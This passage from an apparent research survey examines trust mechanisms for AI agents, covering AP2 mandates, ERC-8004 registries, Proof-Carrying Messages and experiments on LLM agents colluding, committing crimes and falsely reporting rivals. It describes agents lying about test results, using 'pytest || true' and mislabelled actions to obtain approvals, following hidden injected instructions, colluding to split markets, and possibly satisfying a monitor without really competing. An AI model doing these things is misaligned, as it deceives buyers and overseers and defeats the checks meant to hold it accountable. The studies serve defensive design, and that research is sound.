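The payment mandate contains only the checkout's fingerprint. AP2 requires the seller to use a signature method that produces a different result each time, so that no one can work out the order from the fingerprint. The fingerprint covers this unpredictable signature, which serves the same purpose as the salt in rock-paper-scissors. Both firms' signatures also protect the terms. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains that, in one shopping protocol, the signature from the buyer's side also covers the seller's signature, so neither firm can later substitute another price.

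These are environment-enforced rules, because firms outside the buyer's agent can refuse the payment. If a message with hidden instructions persuades the agent to spend $12,000, the credential provider won't release the payment details. The agent can still waste up to $10,000 on poor sensors from a bad supplier, as long as the sensors match the description the manager approved.

One of AP2's rules depends partly on the agent. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another until it receives a rejection, because otherwise it could use one approval for several purchases. A dishonest agent could still present mandates to two sellers at once. Each seller would see only its own valid mandate, so the credential provider, which receives both payment requests, is in the best position to stop the second.

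AP2 also verifies very little about the seller. The signed checkout doesn't show that the seller has 500 sensors. The receipts show that the firms accepted the order and the payment, but not that a parcel arrived. If the buyer complains, the mandates and receipts are good evidence of what each side agreed to. AP2 leaves others to define how to settle the dispute and how one shopping agent could pass its authority to another.

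### ERC-8004: a public register of agents

ERC-8004 (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is meant to help agents choose partners they have never met. The first draft appeared in August 2025, and the standard went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. It defines three registries, each run by a smart contract.

| Registry | What the contract checks | What users take on trust |
|---|---|---|
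| Identity | Who controls an agent's entry, and that the owner of a new payment wallet has agreed to its use | That the agent's description is true |
| Reputation | That the reviewer is not listed as the agent's owner or operator | That the reviewer dealt with the agent and gave an honest score |
| Validation | That the answer comes from the validator named in the request | That the validator checked the work properly |

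The identity registry in Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. Anybody can check who controls an entry, but a later version of the standard acknowledges that it "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious".

Many entries do not lead to a working agent. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration on the ledgers Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, more than 170,000 agents in total. A valid description file and at least one service that responded were found for 3 per cent of the agents on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base. More than half of the Ethereum entries had no link to a file. Owners had created nearly half of the Ethereum entries in batches, the largest containing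 182 agents.

The reputation registry has become more open since the early drafts, which required an agent to authorise a customer before the customer could leave feedback. That rule kept out hostile strangers but also let the agent avoid critics. In the version that Xiong and colleagues studied, the contract stops an agent's owner and operators from rating it, but an owner can get round this by using another account, so the registry is vulnerable to Sybil attacks. The median cost of a feedback entry was about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two ledgers.

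The scores are also hard to compare. Reviewers choose what to measure and label it themselves, so one might enter 99 for a service's percentage uptime and another might enter 5 for five stars. The average of the two would be useless to a buyer. A reviewer can attach proof of payment, which would at least show that money changed hands, but Xiong and colleagues found that feedback was rarely tied to a verifiable interaction. They concluded that the registry could not serve as a trust signal in its current form.

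The validation registry is meant to provide the missing check on an agent's work. A validator might repeat the job, with a deposit at risk if it answers falsely, or check a cryptographic proof that the agent ran the right program. It then records a score from 0 to 100. But under the 2025 text, the agent's owner requests the validation and names the validator, so a buyer would need its own list of trusted validators. The standard also leaves any penalty for a bad validator to other systems. Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry operating on the three ledgers by mid-May 2026, so the standard was in use without its strongest form of evidence.

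### Six bases of trust

Hu and Rong distinguish six grounds for trusting an agent: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. They published their comparison in November 2025, before A2A v1.0 and AP2 v0.2. The table below applies their categories to the newer versions.

| Basis of trust | A2A v1.0 | AP2 v0.2 | ERC-8004, as live in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brief**: a credential that an issuer has signed | Optional signature on the Agent Card | Mandates signed by the user or a trusted provider | None required |
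| **Claim**: the agent's own description | Skills, task states and results | The seller's stock and the agent's choice of goods | The description file |
| **Proof**: cryptographic evidence of an action or state | None for the work itself | Fingerprints that tie the approval and payment to one checkout | Control of the entry and wallet; none for the work itself |
| **Stake**: a deposit that the agent can lose | None | None | Planned through validators |
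| **Reputation**: feedback from others | None | None | Public scores |
| **Constraint**: limits on what the agent can do | Left to each server | Limits on goods, price and time | None on the agent's work |

A prompt can't make a language model produce a valid credential from an outside issuer, so credentials protect well against an agent that invents its qualifications. But Hu and Rong warn that credentials can outlast the good behaviour they certify. Agents can quickly update their own claims and need them to find partners, but a model may claim a skill it lacks without intending to deceive.

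AP2 has the strongest checks because it covers only purchases, where firms can compare a number with a limit. A2A has to handle every kind of task, and no single test would suit them all. The most obvious gap in the table is proof that work was done. If the seller's agent reports "the sensors passed inspection", none of the three protocols currently gives the buyer a way to check.

### Messages that carry their own evidence

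In October 2026, Ghosh proposed Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM) to fill this gap. In his main example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81 and makes three claims:

- Alice, a member of staff, approved refunds of up to $200 for this order.
- The tests of the refund software passed.
- Agent A fetched the order from api.example.com.

Agent A could be wrong about all three claims. It might have followed instructions hidden in an email, or its language model might have reported a failed test as a success. A signature from agent A wouldn't make any of the claims more reliable.

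Under PCM, a separate program called the attesting signer holds the signing keys instead of agent A. It also keeps a log that the agent cannot write to. Before agent A uses a tool, it must ask the signer, which allows the action, refuses it or asks a person. For important actions, a separate executor runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. Agent A can also run tools itself and report what happened, but the signer marks that result as the agent's own claim.

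When agent A sends the refund request, it attaches the log records that support each claim, and the signer signs the whole message. PCM uses a tree of fingerprints to show that a record belongs to the log. The signer hashes the records' fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint covers the entire log. Agent A then only has to send one neighbouring fingerprint from each level of the tree, which is 20 fingerprints for a log of a million records. Agent B can use them to recalculate the top fingerprint and compare it with the one the signer signed, without contacting anybody or seeing the other records.

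Agent B then gives each claim one of three results.

| Claim | Proven | Unproven | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice approved this refund | Linked records show that she approved these terms | There is no evidence, or it doesn't settle what she approved | She approved something else, or no record shows her approval |
| The tests passed | An independent executor ran this exact test command and it succeeded | The only evidence is agent A's own report | The executor recorded a failure, or the command doesn't reliably report one |
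| Agent A reached the website | A network monitor or independent executor recorded the connection | The records show only an attempt to connect | No record mentions the website |

If any claim fails, agent B rejects the message. If no claim fails but some remain unproven, agent B may read the message but should treat the unproven claims as assertions by agent A. With only two results, agent B would have to treat a claim without evidence as either true or false. The "unproven" result protects honest agents that have lost their records. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, PCM marked all of them unproven and rejected none.

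An agent that cannot alter the log can still choose misleading names and commands. It might ask to read a file, label this action "refund-81-approved", and get Alice to approve it. The log would then contain a genuine approval of something called "refund-81-approved". PCM therefore requires the approval, the request that Alice answered and the record of the action, and compares the action with the refund. An agent could also run its tests with the command "pytest || true", which reports success even if every test fails. PCM accepts only a single plain command that starts with one of 42 listed test programs.

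PCM also limits what agent A may ask for. Alice's approval creates a "grant" for refunds of up to $200 on order 81, so a request for $500 fails. If she allows agent A to pass the grant on, it can give another agent a limit of $150 but not $250. AP2 v0.2 does not cover this delegation between agents. A grant from a person lasts at most 24 hours, and nobody can withdraw it before it expires.

The receiver has to trust the signer, since anyone who controls its key can forge the records as well as the messages. Ghosh assumes that the signer runs separately from the agents. If the seller runs the signer in a sale between two firms, PCM protects the buyer from a confused or hijacked agent, but not from a dishonest seller.

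PCM v0.1 can check only claims that tests passed, that a person approved something, that an agent reached a website, or that an agent wrote a particular file. None of these would show that the sensors had left the warehouse. Checking a claim about delivery would need a new set of rules and somebody independent to record the scan.

### A test with 712 lies

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, which he created by running real software tests, fetching pages from a local server, writing files and recording approvals. He labelled each message according to what had actually happened. There were 712 lies of 16 kinds, including invented events, altered records, expired grants and replays (genuine old messages sent again).

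He compared PCM with plain A2A and with models of six protocols already in use. Three check who sent a message: A2A with signed cards, Fetch.ai's uAgents, and an internet standard for signing web requests. The other three are SCITT, a standard for public logs of signed statements, and two payment protocols, AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent.

| Receiver's checks | Lies accepted (of 712) | What the checks caught |
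|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 | Nothing |
| A2A v1.0 with signed Agent Cards | 712 | Nothing, because the messages themselves carry no signature |
| uAgents | 702 | Messages replayed to the wrong receiver |
| Signed web requests | 682 | 30 of the 50 replays |
| SCITT | 550 | Forged or missing log records |
| Verifiable Intent | 509 | Mostly false approvals and grants |
| AP2 v0.2 | 504 | Mostly false approvals and grants |
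| AP2, SCITT and signed web requests together | 365 | Lies that any of the three caught |
| PCM v0.1 | 10 | Everything except some out-of-date evidence |

The SCITT result shows why PCM needs rules about meaning as well as a log. SCITT could detect a record that didn't belong to the log, but it had no rule connecting the record to the claim, so a liar could attach a genuine record of one event to a false statement about another.

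PCM rejected 626 of the lies and marked 76 as unproven. A receiver that acted on unproven messages would accept 86 lies instead of 10, which is still far fewer than the other protocols accepted. PCM also wrongly rejected two honest messages from agents that had reached a website and received a "page not found" error, because the log recorded the visit only as a failure.

Ghosh designed PCM and the benchmark, and chose the kinds of lie it tests. He modelled the rival protocols from their specifications rather than running their software. The AP2 model rejected 63 false approvals only because the messages lacked details it needed, and counting those as accepted would raise its accepted total from 504 to 567. AP2 was also bound to do badly on the 450 lies about tests, websites and files, because it was designed to check purchases. The comparison is good evidence that current protocols don't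 verify reports of work, which is also clear from their specifications, but it is weaker evidence of how PCM would perform against lies that Ghosh hadn't thought of.

The final score also comes from a second run, after Ghosh had corrected PCM's rules. In the earlier run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. Six used an approval for a different action or a smaller refund, such as an approval for $5 to support a request for $50. Another seven used an internet address with a leading zero, 0127.0.0.1, which the test computer and PCM's rules interpreted as different addresses. Ghosh added only 47 messages for the second run, so most of its messages were of kinds he had already used to find faults. A test by somebody else with new lies would be more convincing.

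The overhead is small. A request with one claim is typically 4 to 6 kilobytes, and the receiver can check it in about a millisecond. An honest sender waits about a second for the signer to cover its latest records.

### When the evidence is out of date

All ten lies that PCM accepted were based on genuine but outdated records. In five cases, a set of tests passed, somebody changed the code, and the tests then failed, but the sender reported only the pass. In the other five, an agent wrote a file twice and presented the record of the first version as current.

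PCM counted these claims as proven because it checks whether an event happened, not whether its result still holds. The sender chooses which records to attach, so it can leave out the later failure. Similarly, a seller that logged 500 sensors in stock at nine o'clock and sold them all at ten could mislead another buyer at eleven by sending the nine o'clock record.

Ghosh recommends that receivers set an age limit for each kind of request and apply it to the oldest record in the evidence, because a sender can always add a newer one. If the receiver knows when the code last changed, it can refuse any test result from before then. For a file, it can compare the fingerprint in the claim with that of the file it holds, and a match rules out any later change.

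For a future version, Ghosh has designed a form of evidence that includes every record from the cited event up to the moment the message was signed. The records are linked, so the sender couldn't leave one out unnoticed. Each record would add about a kilobyte. But the records cover only one agent's session. They would show that the same agent had sold the sensors at ten o'clock, but not that another of the seller's agents had done so in its own session. To rule that out, the seller would have to reserve the sensors for the buyer in a stock system that all its agents use.

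## Whether rules hold without enforcement, and whether prevention beats punishment

Better evidence protects a buyer only if agents keep their promises or face consequences when they don't. In 2026, some researchers tested whether agents follow a written rule that isn't enforced, and others compared penalties for breaking a rule with systems that block the forbidden action.

### A written ban and an enforced one

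In January 2026, *Institutional AI* reported an experiment in which language-model agents ran two competing firms. In each round, each agent chose how much of products A and B to make, and each product's price fell as its total supply rose. Economists call this Cournot competition.

The firms can earn more by dividing the market between them. The experiment copied a set-up by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which a product's price was $100 minus half the total quantity. Suppose firm 1 makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. If each firm chooses its best response to the other, firm 1 makes about 47 units of A and 27 of B and earns $1,444 a round. If firm 1 makes only A and firm 2 makes only B, each sells 60 units and earns $1,800, which is $356 more, and customers pay $70 a unit instead of $63.

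The experiment paired three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in six ways and ran 90 trials under each of three regimes. The agents could not message each other. Under the first regime, they only had to maximise long-run profit. Under the second, their instructions also prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output, and warned that somebody might be monitoring them. Under the third, a program outside the agents watched the market and penalised them.

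The monitoring part of this program was ordinary code with fixed thresholds, and it read only public results. It looked for four patterns:

- both firms changing their output in the same direction at once;
- the firms' quantities staying unusually close together for several rounds;
- one firm dominating a product;
- a firm concentrating on one product.

To measure dominance, the monitor squared each firm's share of a product's sales and added the squares. The result is 0.5 if two firms sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything. In the example above, it is 0.54 when the firms compete and 1 when they divide the market.

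A second part of the program applied the penalties, which rose in steps:

| Step | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A public notice, with no loss of money | Expires after a set time |
| Fine | 35, then 75, then 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | Two rounds of improvement earn a credit that lowers the fine by one level |
| Suspension | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | Expires after a set time |

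The designers set the penalties with a deterrence condition in mind:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, p is the probability that the monitor's evidence leads to a penalty, and S is the expected loss when it does. The calculation is the same as for a seller tempted to keep both the money and the sensors. In the example, Δπ is $356. A fine of 35 per cent on a profit of $1,800 is $630, which deters collusion if the firm expects to be fined in at least 56 per cent of the rounds in which it colludes. With a fine of 100 per cent, that threshold falls to 20 per cent.

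The experiment graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) by comparing each run with ordinary competition.

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The written ban produced no reliable improvement. It lowered the average grade for two Grok agents from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for two GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the grade in all six pairings. The threat of enforcement alone did not make the firms comply, since the program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

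The comparison probably overstates the effect of enforcement somewhat. Each round, agents under review received a notice advising them to "diversify across commodities", and no regime included this advice without the fines. But the written ban had also explicitly forbidden specialisation and achieved little, so the advice is unlikely to explain most of the difference. The experiment also measured collusion partly with the monitor's own metrics, so agents could have learned to satisfy the monitor without competing much harder. A larger doubt is whether the result applies to real markets. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that studies of this kind rely on heavily restricted set-ups, often with only two agents.

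### When written rules change behaviour

Other experiments found that written instructions can work. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, had two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds, again without messages. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the agents scored 0.569 without regulation and 0.242 when their instructions warned them about monitoring. Even with the warning, six of the seven runs ended above the competitive price.

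A financial penalty, which grew as a firm continued to overcharge, lowered the index further, to 0.080. The agents received no explanation of the penalty and saw only that high prices had become less profitable. Garra searched their written plans and found no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator. The penalty worked better than the warning, although only the warning stated the rule.

The owner's instructions affected the index more than twice as much as the warning did. The agents in these runs were told to avoid actions that "undermine profitability". Other agents, whose instructions mentioned aggressive pricing and reminded them that lower prices usually sell more, had an index of −0.166 without regulation. The difference between the two sets of instructions was 0.735. A buyer cannot read the instructions that the seller gave its agent, which is a problem for anyone who relies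 on a written rule. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the experiment used one model and only seven runs per condition.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. The same model colluded more under the written ban in the Cournot experiment. This may be because it was easier to see how to comply in Keppo and colleagues' pricing game, where an agent can obey by charging less. In the Cournot game, a firm that concentrates on the product it makes most cheaply seems to be making a sensible business decision, and the ban also told agents to maximise their own profit. A written rule is more likely to work if the agent can tell which action would comply and its other instructions don't conflict with the rule.

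### Unwritten rules that agents enforce themselves

Collusion without messages also depends on an unwritten rule that each firm must keep prices high or the other will start a price war. No outside system enforces this rule, yet it often holds. Keppo and colleagues tested the conditions under which it holds, mainly with agents based on DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
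|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents that care only about immediate profit | About 0% |
| Two agents, one with less data about its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results mostly fit the theory of repeated games. As in the gossip experiment, the unenforced rule held best when the agents valued future profit. It also held better when both could notice a breach, because an agent that can't see its rival's prices can't credibly threaten to punish a cut. More sellers usually make such a rule harder to sustain, but here three agents charged higher prices than two did.

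Rules that would benefit everyone often fail because agents lack a direct way to retaliate. Piatti and colleagues (2024) asked groups of agents to share resources such as a fishery without exhausting them. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, 43 of the 45 combinations of model and scenario ended in collapse. *PAVE* (2026) adds that only the most capable models sustained cooperation, and did so through their own reasoning. It also notes that earlier studies had not examined what agents do after enforcement stops partway through. A marketplace operator would want to know, for example, whether traders would stay honest if the monitor stopped working for a week.

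### Four ways to make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supporting cooperation. It tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each agent to maximise its own points. In its version of the dilemma, two players who cooperate get two points each, and two who defect get one each. If only one defects, it gets three and the other gets nothing.

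With no support, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they were reasoning models. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most games. This counts against the idea, suggested by the group sanctions experiment, that reasoning is what makes models selfish.

All four mechanisms can make cooperation the sensible choice for a selfish player:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, so they play five rounds on average. If both always cooperate, each expects ten points. A player that defects at once gets three points, then one point a round from a partner that no longer cooperates, for an expected total of seven.
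- **Reputation.** Players meet a new partner each round and can see what that partner did recently. A player that defects now may find that later partners defect against it.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them. It might cooperate if both players use it and defect if only one does. A player then gains nothing by staying outside and defecting against one that uses the mediator.
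- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on their choices. Suppose a player that defects against a cooperator must pay it two points. The defector then ends up with one point instead of three, and the cooperator with two instead of none. Cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does.

For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed terms and the agents voted on which to use. The table gives average scores over all four games, scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the scores after a simulation in which owners gradually switched to the models that earned most.

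| Mechanism | Average score | After owners switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The two best mechanisms, contracts and mediation, are environment-enforced, even though the agents wrote the terms. The game made the contract payments and carried out the mediator's choices, and no agent could refuse. Repetition and reputation left the agents to discipline one another. Repetition also fails if all the agents stop cooperating at once. This happened when Anthropic had its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, and they settled on the same strategy and defected together.

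Without a mechanism to support cooperation, competition between models eliminated the cooperative ones, whereas with repetition, mediation or contracts, it eliminated those that didn't cooperate even when it was to their advantage. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 under mediation because it often didn't use the mediator. Better agents may therefore make a market more stable if it has well-designed mechanisms, but make it worse if it has none.

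Reputation did far worse here than in the RepuNet experiment, where it brought cooperation above 80 per cent. One difference is that RepuNet agents could drop a bad partner, whereas Tewolde and colleagues assigned partners at random. Their agents also used the records badly, cooperating less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Being unable to drop a partner cannot be the whole explanation, because gossip produced high cooperation among reasoning models that didn't choose their partners either.

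### One market under eight sets of rules

A one-round game leaves out much of what makes trade difficult, such as finding partners and agreeing on quantities. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market with 18 agents, all using DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods. It lost one point for each unit it made and gained three for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. An agent that made two units and traded them for one unit of each of the other goods therefore gained a net four points. An agent could also take a partner's goods and send nothing back.

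The market ran for 200 rounds. Ng and Shen added four attackers after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150. These attackers were simple programs that cheated on every trade. In every version, the agents could talk to their trading partners privately and to everyone publicly. The table shows the points earned by the average honest agent.

| Mechanism | How it worked | First 50 rounds, no attackers | Last 50 rounds, 16 attackers | All 200 rounds |
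|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Carried out both sides of a trade | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Cutting ties | Agents could drop partners and seek new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Warned, fined and suspended frequent cheats | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Talk alone | No formal mechanism | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that broke a signed contract paid six points | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
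| Public reputation | Everyone could see each agent's score | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | Victims could pay one point to file a complaint | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent could spend one point to take three from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Contracts, courts and sanctions already did worse than talk in the first 50 rounds, when there were no attackers, so their main problem was the burden they placed on ordinary trade.

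Under contracts, an agent had to propose terms and wait for its partner to review and sign them before either could deliver. Agents rejected 723 of 4,817 contracts and let another 725 expire. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 under talk alone. Total points fell by only 7 per cent, so the average contract trade must have been larger or more useful. But agents that would have delivered anyway gained little from the extra steps.

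The contracts also punished cheating without preventing it. Agents broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due. The penalty was always six points regardless of the trade's size, so an agent that kept three units it had promised and swapped them elsewhere for goods worth nine points would still come out ahead. Tewolde and colleagues got much better results from contracts because one vote set the terms and the game applied the payments automatically.

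A victim needed at least a 60 per cent chance of winning for a complaint to the court to be worthwhile. It paid one point to complain and received three if it won, for a gain of two. If the court rejected the complaint, the victim lost the fee and a further two points. A guilty agent paid five points, so each successful complaint left the two parties with three fewer points between them.

Ng and Shen conclude that agents rarely used the court and left others to spend points on sanctions, which is the second-order problem again. But that cannot fully explain the low scores. If the agents had ignored the court or the sanctions, the market should have done about as well as with talk alone. The agents may have lost points by punishing one another, since each sanction destroyed four points in total. They may also have traded less for fear of punishment. The low scores could also be partly due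 to chance.

The mediator was easier to use. An agent could hand it a trade in one step without paying a fee, and if both sides did so, neither could cheat. Agents used it for 58 per cent of trades. It could always deliver the goods because they existed only inside the program, an advantage a real mediator would lack. To give the same guarantee in the sensor sale, a mediator would need to hold both the $10,000 and the sensors.

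The regulator used a penalty ladder adapted from the Cournot experiment. Honest agents earned only about 7 per cent more under the regulator than with talk, but the outcome was the most equal. Under mediation, agents earned more in total but shared the gains less evenly.

### An attack built on claims nobody could check

Ng and Shen then tried to break the mediated market. They replaced the simple attackers with language-model agents and rewrote the agents' instructions six times. False accusations did little damage at first because honest agents could check them against a public record of trades.

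The sixth version added a claim about motives to a true statement about a trade. An attacker might tell an agent that its partner had completed a trade with it in round 54, which the record confirmed, and then add that the partner was saving its best prices for someone else. Nobody could check the second claim. The attackers sent 1,099 such messages and made 766 trade offers as bait. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. Over the whole run, honest agents earned 1,350 points, 13.3 per cent less than with the simple attackers.

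The market survived because the mediator still guaranteed any trade that two honest agents brought to it, but it couldn't make them willing to trade. In the sensor sale, a host can protect the buyer's money but can't help a reliable seller whose customers have heard that the seller keeps its best stock for others.

Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so these figures need caution. The first version of the attack raised honest agents' earnings by 14 per cent. Ng and Shen suggest that those attackers provided extra trade, but if chance alone can produce a change that large, it could also account for much of the 13.3 per cent loss. The 79-point gap between talk and contracts is too small to settle which is better. The gap between mediation and costly sanctions is much larger, and mediation also had strong results in *CoopEval*, which covered six models, so the top of the ranking is more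 credible than the middle.

### A town with crime

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared prevention and punishment in CoordX World, a simulated town of ten agents. They based it on Emergence World, a simulation by the company Emergence AI. The original town had a constitution and a police station, but reporting a crime had no effect. Outcomes ranged from stable government to the death of every agent, depending on the model. In a town run by a Grok model, all ten agents died within four days, so the researchers chose Grok as a hard test.

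In each game hour, every living agent took a turn. Agents had 39 tools for actions such as talking, working and voting. Four of the tools were for crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and setting fire to buildings. Three studies changed what happened when an agent tried to commit a crime.

| Study | Response to crime | Runs | Crimes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3 | 12.3 |
| 1 | Agents signed every action, with no other response | 3 | 8.7 |
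| 1 | The system refused the crime | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | None | 5 | 38.2 |
| 2 | Penalty if a report succeeded on witness evidence | 5 | 53.4 |
| 2 | Penalty if the signed record confirmed a report | 5 | 52.0 |
| 2 | The system refused the crime | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Penalty if a report succeeded on witness evidence | 5 | 30.8 |
| 3 | Penalty if the signed record confirmed a report | 5 | 23.6 |

Signing alone changed little. Runs with signatures averaged fewer crimes, but the ranges overlapped, from 0 to 33 crimes without signatures and from 3 to 20 with them. A signed message such as "I punched Flora" is good evidence, but it makes no difference unless somebody uses it.

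Refusal guaranteed zero crimes because the system rejected every call to the four crime tools, so its side effects are more informative than the crime count. In Study 1, the system refused 87 attempts, 73 of them by one agent, so refusal stopped the crimes without changing that agent's aims. Another version allowed a limited number of each crime, and in one run the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and switched to punching. A designer who blocks only the most common offence may therefore get more of the others. One of the three towns without crime still collapsed, because its agents ran out of energy.

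The number of crimes rose in Study 2 because the researchers had made crime more rewarding beforehand. Punishment did not reduce crime in that study, but it was rarely used. Victims and witnesses had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and they reported only 54 of 527 crimes under the two systems of punishment.

In Study 3, agents could report a crime from anywhere, and they reported about a third of all crimes. The signed record confirmed 92 per cent of reports, whereas 42 per cent succeeded on witness evidence. Crime was also lower with the record in four of the five pairs of runs. However, the agents with the record were told that a reported crime "is always proven", while the others were told only that it might be. The difference could have come from the evidence, the wording or both.

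Penalties did not stop the main offender, an agent called Anchor, which committed 86 per cent of the crimes in Study 3 and received 54 of the 57 penalties. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one game hour, so the agent typically offended again on its next turn. The lower crime rate with the signed record came from the other nine agents, which committed 11 crimes instead of 28.

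### How many crimes victims must report

The numbers for intimidation show why punishment was too weak even for an agent that weighed costs and gains. A successful act of intimidation gained 80 points of Influence, a measure of standing that also affected wages. A penalty took away 210. If victims and witnesses report a share *r* of crimes, and a report succeeds with probability *q*, crime stops paying when

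*r* × *q* × 210 ≥ 80

If proof is certain, *q* is 1 and *r* must be at least 80/210, or 38 per cent. With witness evidence, the simulation gave reports of intimidation a 48.6 per cent chance of success, based on police figures from New South Wales. The penalty then averages 102 points per report, so *r* must be at least 78 per cent.

In Study 3, agents reported about 33 per cent of crimes. The expected penalty was therefore about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses, both less than the 80 points gained from a crime. The signed record halved the reporting rate needed to make crime unprofitable, but agents still reported too few crimes to reach it.

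The designers could have raised the penalty instead. To deter crime at a reporting rate of 33 per cent, it would have had to be about 242 points with certain proof and about 500 with witnesses. For punching, witness reports succeeded only 30 per cent of the time. If the same gain and penalty applied and victims reported every punch, the expected loss would be 63 points, which is still less than the gain. A larger penalty would deter punching but would also do more harm to any innocent agent that received it.

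In Study 3, offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. A victim that expects retaliation has a reason not to report, and fewer reports mean a lower *r*. Blocking a crime before it happens doesn't depend on anyone being willing to report it.

### Why fines worked on firms but not on Anchor

The firms in the pricing and Cournot experiments had instructions to maximise profit, which fines reduced. Anchor's profile instructed it to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. Losing Influence did not stop it, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as further conflict. This fits Ghoroghi's point that penalties matter only to agents that value what the institution controls.

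That makes punishment unreliable between strangers. A deposit should restrain a seller that wants to make money, but it may not restrain an agent whose owner is paying it to disrupt the buyer's factory, and the buyer can't tell the two apart. A host that holds the $10,000 until delivery protects the buyer's money from both.

The evidence from CoordX World is narrow, however. All the agents used one Grok model, and because Anchor committed most of the crimes, the test of punishment largely tested Anchor's unusual instructions. The runs lasted only two or three game days, which left little time for a reputation to form or for the town to vote an offender out. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also designed the rule system they tested, though they registered their predictions in advance and published every run, which makes selective reporting less likely. They did not measure what honest agents might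 lose when a system refuses actions. One honest program ran the world in all three studies, so the results support refusal in general, not shared records in particular. A fourth study tested a dishonest host.

Refusal also requires a system to recognise a forbidden action when an agent attempts it. Firms can divide a market without any such action. Making 60 units of A and none of B is a normal business decision in any single round, and it becomes evidence of collusion only when both firms keep to their own product. Banning specialisation outright would stop honest firms from making what they make most cheaply. The Cournot regulator therefore had to watch for a pattern over time and punish it afterwards.

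Sometimes a market can avoid both refusal and punishment by changing who takes part. Garra added a third seller that chose prices at random around the old competitive level. The two original agents then charged less than the new competitive price in all seven runs, and nobody had to detect or prove collusion. But somebody has to supply the third seller, and a buyer whose sensors come from only two factories cannot simply add another.

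## How deceptive agents misuse reporting and reputation

Punishment failed in CoordX World partly because victims reported too few crimes, and some who did report became targets of further crimes. More reporting would have helped only if the reports were true. In a market, an agent can profit by falsely reporting an honest competitor, so traders that police one another also need protection from false reports.

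### Three markets where agents could report each other

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, put good and bad agents together in equal numbers and let them report one another for breaking rules. They used three simulated environments, each lasting up to 15 rounds:

- **Social media marketing.** Each agent wrote posts to advertise a product, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourite post. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, banned deceptive claims among other things.
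- **Chatbot competition.** Two agents answered the same request, and five simulated users chose the better answer. The rules came from OpenAI's policies and banned harmful content and deception.
- **A fishery.** Agents decided how many fish to take from a shared lake that began with 3,000. The remaining fish bred, but the fishery collapsed if fewer than 100 were left. The rules required sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

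In the first version, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run.

Ye and Steinhardt made bad agents in two ways. They finetuned some, or trained them further, on a narrow set of examples of bad advice and insecure code that had nothing to do with markets or reporting. The good agents in these runs had the same amount of extra training on good advice and secure code. The other bad agents received hostile instructions instead. The mildest instruction was to win at all costs, the second hinted that the agents could use the rules to eliminate competitors, and the third was an explicit instruction to do so by filing reports.

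### False reports against competitors

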